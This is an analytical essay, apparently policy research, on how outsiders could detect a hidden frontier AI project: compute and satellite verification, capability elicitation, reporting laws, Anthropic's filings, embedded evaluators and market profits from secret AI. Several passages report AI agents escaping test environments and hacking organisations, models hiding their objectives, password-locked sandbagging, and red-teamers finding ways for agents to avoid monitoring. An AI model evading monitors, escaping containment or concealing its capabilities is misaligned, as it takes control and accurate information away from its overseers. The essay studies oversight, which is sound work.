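False alarms limit the approach as well. Suppose that investigators screen 100,000 innocent buildings, and that each method wrongly flags 1% of them.

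| Investigate a building if | Chance of catching a hidden site | Innocent buildings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five methods flags it | 83% | About 4,900 |
| At least two methods flag it | 47% | About 98 |

An agency that can visit only a hundred buildings would have to accept a lower rate of detection. Cheap methods such as imagery are therefore more useful for choosing which buildings to inspect than for proving what is inside them, and a tip from an insider can help more than another satellite.

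Investigators also have to detect different kinds of violation, because a developer could use a hidden cluster or misuse a declared one. If investigators had an 83% chance of catching the first and a 20% chance of catching the second, a sensible developer would misuse the declared cluster, and the chance of catching it would be 20%. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, so better satellites do little good if nobody can check the work inside known data centres.

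### When a company is hiding the site

Most research on verification assumes that a government is hiding the site. Scher and Thiergart have in mind the United States and China checking each other. Each government can close its airspace, order its utilities not to cooperate and use its intelligence services against inspectors. A private company can do none of this in its home country, where courts can order it and its suppliers to produce documents. Tax officials can compare its equipment deductions with the hardware it says it owns, customs officers can trace its imports, and the utility has to know the size of its connection before supplying 10 MW.

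Even a very small project can run into permit rules. The start-up NetworkOcean planned to lower a 0.5 MW test capsule into San Francisco Bay for an hour, and two Californian agencies pointed out that it lacked the required permits. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring data centres may be enough in less hostile settings, such as domestic regulation, but between states they prefer to track chips.

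But a government needs a reason to use these powers. Owning AI chips is legal, and an official who sees a company's electricity bill will not usually suspect a secret model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that early nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspections were under way. States then strengthened the system, which now combines wider inspection rights with tips from national intelligence agencies, and it has had no known major failure since. A regulator that only reads companies' reports could miss undeclared computing capacity in the same way that early inspectors missed undeclared nuclear facilities.

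Rivals, investors and journalists cannot compel anyone to produce records, so they depend on satellite images, public filings and human sources. A company might also build its site in a country with less oversight, or hide it with its own government's help. If its government helped, foreign governments would find the site as hard to detect as a state project, and domestic courts and tax offices might not be allowed to investigate.

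### Undeclared work in a known data centre

A company that already runs large data centres does not need a hidden one. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a 10,000-chip project would have used less than 0.6% of them. If OpenAI had put its research half on one job, at the same efficiency per chip, it could have completed the 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in about 28 hours. Even one data centre can have enough capacity for a large training run. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data centre of the time could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month.

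Outside observers can find a data center and estimate its power capacity without knowing who uses it or for what. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images, cooling equipment and regulatory filings that Google's Omaha site had 237 MW of power for its computers. But it marks Google DeepMind as the site's user only "speculatively", because nothing visible from outside shows whose work the chips are doing. A cloud company that rents out chips knows its customer and can measure how much power the chips use, but it doesn't necessarily know whether the customer is training a new model, testing an old one or serving users.

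Compute accounting is the main proposal for checking what happens inside a data center. A company would declare the jobs it had run, and inspectors would check that those jobs used all the chip-hours its hardware could have delivered. They could rerun small parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched. They could also look for undeclared work by measuring power use or intercepting data passing between chips.

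To notice the 10,000-chip project, inspectors would have to measure OpenAI's compute with an error of less than 0.6%. With an error of 5%, the unexplained part would equal about 87,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about 60% of the Grok 4 run. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that sensors outside the chips would suit only rules that can tolerate substantial errors. Records made by the chips themselves could be more precise, but only if the company could not tamper with them.

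It may be easier to limit what a group of chips can do. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing hardware into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. The approach would require physical inspections but no access to the company's code. It would suit chips that a company said it used only to serve customers, but not the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research.

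A secret training run can look exactly like declared work. Companies run many experiments that never lead to a product, and no law requires them to announce each one. Measurements of power use or data traffic might show that a cluster was training a model, but investigators would have to examine the model itself to learn whether it was unusually capable.

### Smaller and more scattered runs

A training run can be divided among several sites. Google trained an early version of its Gemini model across several data centres, and researchers are finding ways for distant sites to train together while exchanging less data. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. That is below the 10 MW at which satellite detection looks reliable. If dividing the run raised its cost by 30%, a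 government that wanted to break a treaty could easily afford the increase.

Splitting a project also gives investigators more sites to find. Suppose that they had an 83% chance of finding one large site, and that discovering any of the 20 small ones would expose the whole project. If each small site had a chance p of discovery, independently of the others, splitting would help the developer only if

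1 − (1 − p)²⁰ < 83%

This requires p to be below about 8.5%, so each small site would have to be roughly a tenth as likely to be found as the large one. The images suggest that a drop this large is possible. But 20 sites need 20 sets of technicians, deliveries and electricity connections, and a company that rented them would have to deal with many landlords. Splitting is therefore more attractive to a state that already controls suitable buildings than to a company trying to involve few people.

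Falling compute needs are a bigger long-term problem for investigators. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year, while chips perform about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Together, these rates reduce the power needed for the same capability by a factor of 4.8 a year. A training run like Grok 4's, compressed into 100 days, would need about 145,000 H100-equivalents and roughly 145 MW. At these rates, a 10 MW site could produce an equally capable model about 20 months later. The 20-month figure is very rough, because the rates are averages from 2024 and a hidden project would have to learn of the new algorithms or invent its own.

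The 10 MW boundary will correspond to more computing as hardware improves. At Omaha, 10 MW of power for computers now supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that it will support about 23,000 by the third quarter of 2028. Satellite monitoring based on a power threshold would then miss much larger training runs than it does today.

The largest developers benefit from the same improvements and can apply them to far more chips, so a small hidden site would usually reproduce what others had already achieved. To get ahead of the frontier, it would need a much better method, and counting chips or buildings could not reveal that method.

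A small site could achieve more by starting from somebody else's model and skipping the most expensive stage of training. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and a thief might obtain those of a closed one. One of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would therefore also ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The 10,000-chip project could do that much computation in about seven hours. A hundred H100-equivalents in a single container, with no distinctive cooling or power use, could do it in 29 days.

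## Detecting hidden capabilities in a known company

Two companies with the same chips can have very different models. Training methods, data and months of later adjustment all affect what a model can do, and outsiders can't observe any of them. An investigator who has located every chip a company uses must still examine its models, and the company usually decides who can do that.

### What tests miss

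A test result shows the minimum a model can do, because another tester with different instructions, tools or time might get more out of it. Researchers use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's capabilities. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues compared the gains from techniques such as better prompts, access to tools and extra training on a narrow task. Most of the techniques helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

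How capable a model appears also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 2% of its attempts, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't solve such problems. A company that lets it try 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one correct answer. In mathematics, a computer can pick out the correct proof, so the failed attempts use only computing time.

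A model can also have an ability that ordinary tests do not reveal at all. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good worked examples was usually enough to restore the ability without the password. This result is encouraging, but an outside evaluator can use the method only if the company lets it retrain the model, which requires much deeper access than a chat window provides.

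The company also chooses which tests to run and when to publish the results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on safety testing, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. In the article, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained that companies "both do the homework and grade the homework." The public could at least try those models. For an internal model, there may be no results to publish, because the company never ran the full set of tests (as with Anthropic's Model 2) or never thought to measure a skill such as trading. METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before staff start using a model widely, since a test just before public release comes too late to prevent misuse inside the company.

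Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company uses its own models, because answering an employee's request takes the same chips and software as answering a customer's. Someone with good sales figures could estimate how much compute customers need and attribute the rest to staff. But at a company the size of OpenAI, a 10% error in that estimate could hide tens of thousands of H100-equivalents of internal use.

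### Laws on AI reporting

A government can order a company to report what outsiders can't observe. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, some in force and some only proposed, to see whether they could apply to a model that its developer never releases. They read "deploy" broadly, based on wording like that of a Texas bill, which defines it as to "put into effect or commercialize". The "or" suggests that a company can deploy a system without selling it.

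Reaching internal use is not the same as revealing capability, however. One of their examples is a Washington State bill against discrimination by automated tools, which could have covered software that assigns tasks to a company's own research engineers. A ban on discrimination would not tell regulators how good the company's best model was. The instruments that matter most for hidden systems are these:

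| Instrument | Does it reach models used only internally? | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, for large developers | State Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes, through the developer's safety framework | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
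| EU AI Act | Disputed | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Mostly models on their way to the EU market | AI Office | None of its own |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Yes, from the planning of a training run | Department of Commerce | None now |

California has the clearest rule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which is narrower than the reading Stix and colleagues proposed for earlier texts. A company can therefore use a model in-house without publishing the report that must accompany a release. But a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer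 sets. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot request them under the state's records law.

The law's reporting requirements are narrow. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The ability to beat the stock market or win negotiations would not meet this definition by itself.

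Some developers fall outside the rule. The law covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover a trading firm's specialised system. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates, have to send the summaries. Safe Superintelligence has no product and presumably earns much less, but it would still have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days if its model was large enough. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

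Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of internal use. Anthropic's revenue between July and September 2026 was $16.96 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $1 million every eight minutes. From January 2027 the state will issue a yearly report on safety incidents containing only anonymised, combined information, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

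New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, borrows much of its final wording from California's SB 53, including the requirement that developers publish a framework that addresses internal use. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

A former federal rule was better suited to hidden models than either state's, because it applied whether or not a model was released. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations. The order would not have covered a 100-day run on 10,000 H100-equivalents, which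 falls below the threshold. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a single national standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stands unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. If Congress overrode it without passing a similar rule, the confidential summaries would end. Some people suggested making SB 53 the national standard. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the law's transparency but called "mere transparency" insufficient.

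### The European dispute over research

The EU can impose much larger fines. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be almost $1 billion. But the AI Act may not apply to a model the company never sells.

Stix and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act can apply to internal deployment, because it covers "putting into service", which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". They think this reading is consistent with the Act's exemption for research.

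Opponents have several replies based on the text. The definition of putting into service refers to AI systems, while the Act's special duties for general-purpose models apply to models placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. According to a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles), the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses its model only in San Francisco isn't using it in the Union, although access for staff at a Dublin office might count.

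The Act probably does not require a report on a model that an American company uses only internally and only in the United States. But if a model is meant for eventual sale, its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be months before launch. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, but the companies that did, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life and to give the AI Office a detailed report by the time they release it. The AI Office may therefore know about a model before the public does.

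After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked other organisations, the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reported that some lawyers think the research exemption puts such testing beyond the law's reach. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents hacked real organisations' systems, but the companies could argue that nobody had planned a real-world test. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. A decision against the companies would establish that at least some conduct during development is open to inspection, though it might not settle whether the exemption covers a model that stays within its test environment.

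No AI developer needs permission to start using a new model in-house, but other industries do have such rules. Stix and colleagues point out that an American laboratory must register before it possesses certain dangerous pathogens, and that a pesticide maker needs an experimental permit before it tests an unregistered product. In both cases, officials learn about the product long before customers do.

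### What investors are entitled to know

American securities law requires a company to disclose what specific rules call for and forbids it to mislead investors when it speaks. It does not require the company to disclose all material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would consider important.

The Supreme Court explained how to treat uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who sold before the merger became public then sued. The Court held that the importance of a possible event depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter:

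expected effect = probability × magnitude

Suppose a company worth $2 trillion has an internal model with a 10% chance of raising the company's value by a fifth. The expected gain is 2%, or $40 billion. The Court set no numerical cut-off, but that amount would be hard to call trivial. Even so, the company could answer questions with "no comment", because the Court noted that silence is not misleading without a duty to disclose.

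In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission, only over a false statement or a half-truth, which misleads by leaving something out. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and it did not discuss a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel. Investors sued after its business suffered and its shares fell. An AI company that never mentions an internal model makes a pure omission. If it described its best public model as the limit of what it could do, it would be telling a half-truth. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still act against a company that leaves required information out of its filings.

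A stricter rule applies to a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue if it omits a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from misleading them. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. The statement must describe the main risks to the business and any trends or uncertainties that managers know about and reasonably expect to be material.

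This rule protects people who buy shares and lose money. It gives a company a strong reason to reveal that a model is dangerous or may never be fit for release, because the share price could fall when buyers find out. The company has much less reason to reveal that a model is exceptionally good, because hiding good news hurts people who sell too cheaply, as in *Basic*. A seller who was told nothing would have to rely on the weaker anti-fraud rule.

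### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic is the first large test of these rules on a frontier developer. It filed its registration statement (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Buyers paid $83 a share. The first trade, at $111.50, briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

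Anthropic did warn investors about risks from its internal use of AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. If those models misbehaved, they could damage that work, plant flaws in future models or operate outside the company's control. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline". *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's warning that it expects future models to be able to give meaningful help to people developing chemical or biological weapons.

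In the amendment's most revealing statement, Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models suggested it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reported. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, defines this as progress at double the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the change. If computing and better methods normally make models nine times larger in effective scale each year, doubling the rate would make them 81 times larger. As recently as September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

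An attentive investor could learn from these passages that Anthropic expected its research to speed up sharply, and soon. The company names no unreleased model in them and gives no test scores, number of copies or dates. An investor would have had to look up the August Risk Report to find out about Model 2. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes self-improving AI as the core of the business and says Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the company played down the danger to sound more like a normal business.

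Anthropic's mathematician announced the Riemann proof on 20 November, the day after trading began, and indicated that he had been waiting. It is unclear who else at the company knew or for how long. A proof earns nothing directly, so it may not have been material. But it was strong evidence of what the company's models could do, and some investors would surely have wanted to know about it. People who bought at $83 have no obvious complaint, since the news was good. The filing also listed existing shareholders who planned to sell in the offering, and any who did not know about the proof had more reason to complain. Securities rules discourage publicity around an offering so that buyers rely on the prospectus, which gives a company a legitimate reason to delay announcements then.

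As a public company, Anthropic must now file quarterly and annual reports. It also can't give material information to selected investors without making it public, unless they agree to keep it confidential. It does not have to announce each new model. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus, for the public. It could cover the capabilities that matter to people who own no shares.

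### Voluntary risk reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, are already something like that second prospectus. Each describes the position on a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August described the position on 15 July, the full 30 days earlier.

Anthropic's policy requires the reports to cover an internal model only if the company decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already reported on, either by acting against the company's intentions or by automating AI research. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. A model that falls short of this standard may never appear in a report. If Anthropic decides between reports that a model meets the standard, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. But if staff started using a model just after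 a reporting date, and Anthropic judged it significantly riskier only when writing the next report, the model could go unreported for about seven months.

These reports cover the dangers of a model, so they are a poor guide to the advantages it could bring. Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes ways a model might sabotage safety research, copy itself out of the company or distort decisions in major governments. Readers would have to guess from other evidence whether the model could give its owner an edge in a market.

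Anthropic may also cut sensitive passages from the public version, though it promises to disclose that each cut exists. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the cuts are too large for readers to judge its conclusions themselves. If the November warning in the S-1 proves correct, Anthropic's models will soon cross that threshold. The company must also arrange an outside review, public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its directors. At least 200 employees also receive the uncut report, which is a real check on a company that wants to mislead the public in writing. If we assume, for illustration, that each employee has a 1% chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 87%.

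The larger weakness is that Anthropic can change the policy. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities got too far ahead of safety work. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the most significant in the policy's history. Although it reduced what Anthropic promised to do, it also committed the company to disclose more by introducing the Risk Reports. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

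SB 53 gives companies' promises some legal force, because large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. But they can amend a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy, so violating the policy would not necessarily be illegal.

### Evaluators inside the company

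An outside expert with access to staff, code and internal records can find things that a company did not think to report or preferred not to. In 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. METR published the results in October as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. The researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

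Nobody could have discovered that gap by testing a finished model through a chat window. Evaluators need deeper access, and what they find also depends heavily on the questions they get to ask. These two evaluators were studying monitoring, but one looking for an undisclosed system would need a list of recent training runs and internal models, and some way to check it against the company's use of compute. Otherwise the company could hand over its second-best model, and a thorough evaluation would miss the best one.

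According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic intends to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company for a time, even if its rivals do not. This is promising, but a company can stop inviting evaluators, and it usually decides what they may publish. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem for formal reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish criticism if they leave out confidential details. Stix and colleagues suggest rewarding companies for openness. A government could provide energy or better security to a developer that shared information about its internal systems.

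### Employees who speak out

All of these arrangements work better if employees can safely contradict the company. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that the company has broken the law, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

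The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who stumbled on a secret project might not qualify. An employee who thought the company was deceiving investors could go to the SEC, which can pay whistleblowers a share of large penalties and forbids companies from obstructing such reports. But if the company had merely kept quiet about an impressive model, there might be no violation to report.

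A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult the boundaries are in practice. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". (Balesni was one of Stix's co-authors on *AI Behind Closed Doors*.) According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

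The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent to METR, what OpenAI had authorised and how it had treated similar cases. Both could be partly true. An employee can share something for good reasons and still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI has a reasonable interest in controlling what information staff share, since a company that could not trust its staff to respect limits would probably give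 evaluators less access. But work like METR's monitoring report depends on candid conversations with staff. That report, published 13 days after the announcement, embarrassed OpenAI but was useful to everyone else.

The Californian law may not protect an employee who tells an outside evaluator more than management approved, even if the company invited the evaluator. The law protects reports to public authorities and to responsible people inside the company, but METR is a private organisation, so the employee may have to rely on the company's goodwill.

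## How a hidden system could earn money and move prices

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a company that grows rich from a secret AI. Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* (2017) reprints much of the story. The Omega team, a small group inside a technology company, builds a system called Prometheus that excels at programming AI systems. Prometheus spends a Friday redesigning itself in a sealed computer room, and by nightfall the team puts it to work making money. Three months later the team owns one of the world's largest media companies, whose customers don't know who makes its films.

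Tegmark wrote the story to imagine what a superintelligence might make possible, not as a business plan. But he gives prices and daily revenues, so readers can check how well the plan would work.

### The Omega team's accounts

The team starts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks such as transcribing audio. Prometheus can handle about half of the task types. Each dollar the team spends on cloud computing brings in more than two, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the money grows eightfold a day. The team stops at about $1 million a day because more would attract attention.

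The real Mechanical Turk marketplace would probably have stopped the Omega team much sooner. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis estimated in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018) that a little over 2,000 people were working on the site at any moment. Hara and colleagues found the same year that the median worker earned about $2 an hour. Those figures suggest that all the workers combined earned around $100,000 a day. The estimate is crude, but the Omega team would need about ten times that, from only half the task types.

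The team also works under thousands of false names. Every payment has to go into an account, and banks must check who their customers are. This is ordinary fraud, and a suspicious compliance officer could expose it without knowing anything about AI. The computing would be visible too. Half a million dollars a day would rent between 7,000 and 14,000 chips around the clock at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed. In the story, Amazon both rents out the computers and runs the marketplace, so it has evidence of both the computing and the marketplace activity.

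Next the team rejects the stock market, because new rules on derivatives have limited the options and it expects to earn more by selling its own products. It rejects computer games because Prometheus might escape through the code. It settles on animated series, with the first episode free and each later one costing 49 cents. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and passes $100 million a day after three months.

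Earning $100 million a day at 49 cents an episode would require selling about 204 million episodes daily, or one for every 40 people alive. Prometheus can make any number of series, but viewers have limited free time, and a new company needs time to become known in every country. Tegmark accepts that success on this scale would make people suspicious. In the story, outsiders speculate that the company has strong AI, and it responds with spokespeople, hired screenwriters and a confusing network of subcontractors. The cover story therefore requires a large staff who don't know the secret but could notice that they never meet an animator. The team also builds data centres owned by shell companies, which would hide who is behind them, though people could still see the buildings.

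Disguising a hidden system's work would be easier in 2026 than in 2017 in one respect. A studio with computer-made films would have caused a sensation in 2017, but a company's use of AI no longer surprises anyone, so it has to hide only which model it uses. However, its competitors can buy good models too. The company can charge only for what its hidden system does better than public ones, so with a one-month lead it has about a month to sell each improvement before others can match it.

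### Three sources of profit

| Source of profit | When the money arrives | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecasts of prices, harvests or company results | When events prove the forecast right | The size of the markets, and trading costs |
| Advance knowledge of the firm's own breakthrough | When other people learn of it or feel its effects | The law, and uncertainty about how markets will react |
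| Goods or services that the system helps to make | With each sale | Demand, and rivals with public models |

The Omega team relies on sales, which suit a company that wants to stay hidden because customers get something they value and have little reason to ask how the company made it. Staying hidden is harder for traders, because somebody on the other side of each successful trade would have been better off refusing it.

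Trading costs can cancel the profit from a small forecasting advantage. Suppose a system correctly predicts whether a price will rise or fall by 1% in 51% of cases. On a trade of $1 million, it expects to gain $200. Ten thousand independent trades would earn $2 million on average, give or take about $1 million. But a trading cost of 0.02% would take the full $200 from each trade. The system would need cheap trading, many unrelated bets, or a much larger advantage on a few bets.

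### What secret knowledge is worth in a market

In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), Jack Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge means learning early what everyone will learn anyway, while discovery means finding out something that might otherwise stay unknown. A trader who hears a day early that a harvest has failed can buy grain cheaply from people who would have kept it had they known. The trader gets richer and the sellers poorer, but there is no more grain than before. The early news benefits society only if someone can use it to do something useful, such as shipping in more grain.

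Inventors know in advance how their inventions will affect prices. Hirshleifer gave the example of Eli Whitney, whose cotton gin separated cotton fibre from seed. Rivals copied the machine, and Whitney spent years in court over the patent. Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney could have speculated in assets the machine would make more valuable, such as land suited to growing cotton. An AI company could similarly buy shares in power producers or chip makers. It could also sell short the companies its system was about to displace, by borrowing their shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less.

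A company that trades on its own secret AI breakthrough wants the news to come out once it has placed its bets, because prices will not move until other people learn of it. Such trading rewards secrecy only while the company is buying, so it is a poor way to fund a secret that has to last for years.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, 1980) explains why better-informed traders can always find some profit in markets. If prices already reflected everything that research could uncover, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do it. Prices therefore have to stay inaccurate enough for trading profits to cover that cost. If research becomes cheaper, more people do it, until the profit falls to roughly the new cost. An AI system that cut the cost of analysing a company from $10,000 to $10 could earn a lot for the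 first firm to have it, but not much once several trading firms had similar systems.

Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) can be used to estimate the profit from trading on private information. In the paper's simplest model, one trader knows what a share is worth. Others, called noise traders, buy and sell at random, perhaps because they need cash. A dealer sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at the best estimate of the share's value given that total.

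Suppose that the dealer raises the price by λ for each share ordered, and that the informed trader knows the share is worth d more than its starting price. A purchase of x shares then earns, on average,

profit = x × (d − λx)

Profit is highest when x = d ÷ 2λ. The dealer expects the trader to do this and chooses λ to break even on average. If σᵥ is the standard deviation (the typical size of the uncertainty) of the share's value and σᵤ is the standard deviation of noise trading, the solution is

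λ = σᵥ ÷ 2σᵤ

expected profit = σᵥ × σᵤ ÷ 2

With σᵥ at $10 and σᵤ at 1 million shares, λ is $5 per million shares and the expected profit is $5 million. If the share is worth $10 more than the dealer thinks, the informed trader buys a million shares, which pushes the price up by $5 on average, and earns the remaining $5 on each share. Buying 1.5 million shares would earn only $3.75 million, because it would raise the price by $7.50.

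The trade also halves the dealer's uncertainty, measured as variance (the square of the standard deviation), from 100 to 50. So anyone who watches the price learns half of what the trader knew. Kyle also showed that a trader who splits the order into many small ones over the trading period can expect to double the profit, to $10 million, but by the end of the period the price reflects everything the trader knew.

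The profit falls quickly if other firms have the same information. The same algebra with several informed traders, each acting alone, gives these results:

| Traders with the same information | Expected profit for each | Share of the uncertainty that the price removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.0 million | 50% |
| 2 | $2.4 million | 67% |
| 5 | $0.75 million | 83% |
| 10 | $0.29 million | 91% |

A second firm with an equally good forecasting system would therefore cut the first firm's income by more than half. Members of a consortium would earn more by acting as a single trader, but each would be tempted to trade separately for its own profit.

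### Why large profits are hard to hide

Kyle's dealer knows that an informed trader may be present. Real dealers would not know about a hidden AI system, so at first they might react too little to its orders. If λ were only half as large, at $2.50 for every million shares, the informed trader would expect $10 million instead of $5 million. Noise traders would lose $2.5 million and dealers would lose $7.5 million. Dealers who keep losing money to one customer soon change their prices or stop trading with that customer, so the extra profit would last only until they noticed their losses.

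The sums are also small compared with the cost of frontier AI. If each such opportunity earned $5 million, a developer would need 4,800 a year, or 19 every trading day, to cover about $24 billion in annual research compute. Larger markets offer larger profits because expected profit rises with noise trading, but the largest markets also attract the most competition.

Large positions also become public through regulatory filings. In the United States, investment managers who hold at least $100 million of listed shares must report their holdings every quarter, and anyone who acquires more than 5% of a public company must report that within days. Brokers and exchanges see the trades themselves. These records could lead a competitor or an investigator to ask how one firm was so often right, even though none of them would mention AI.

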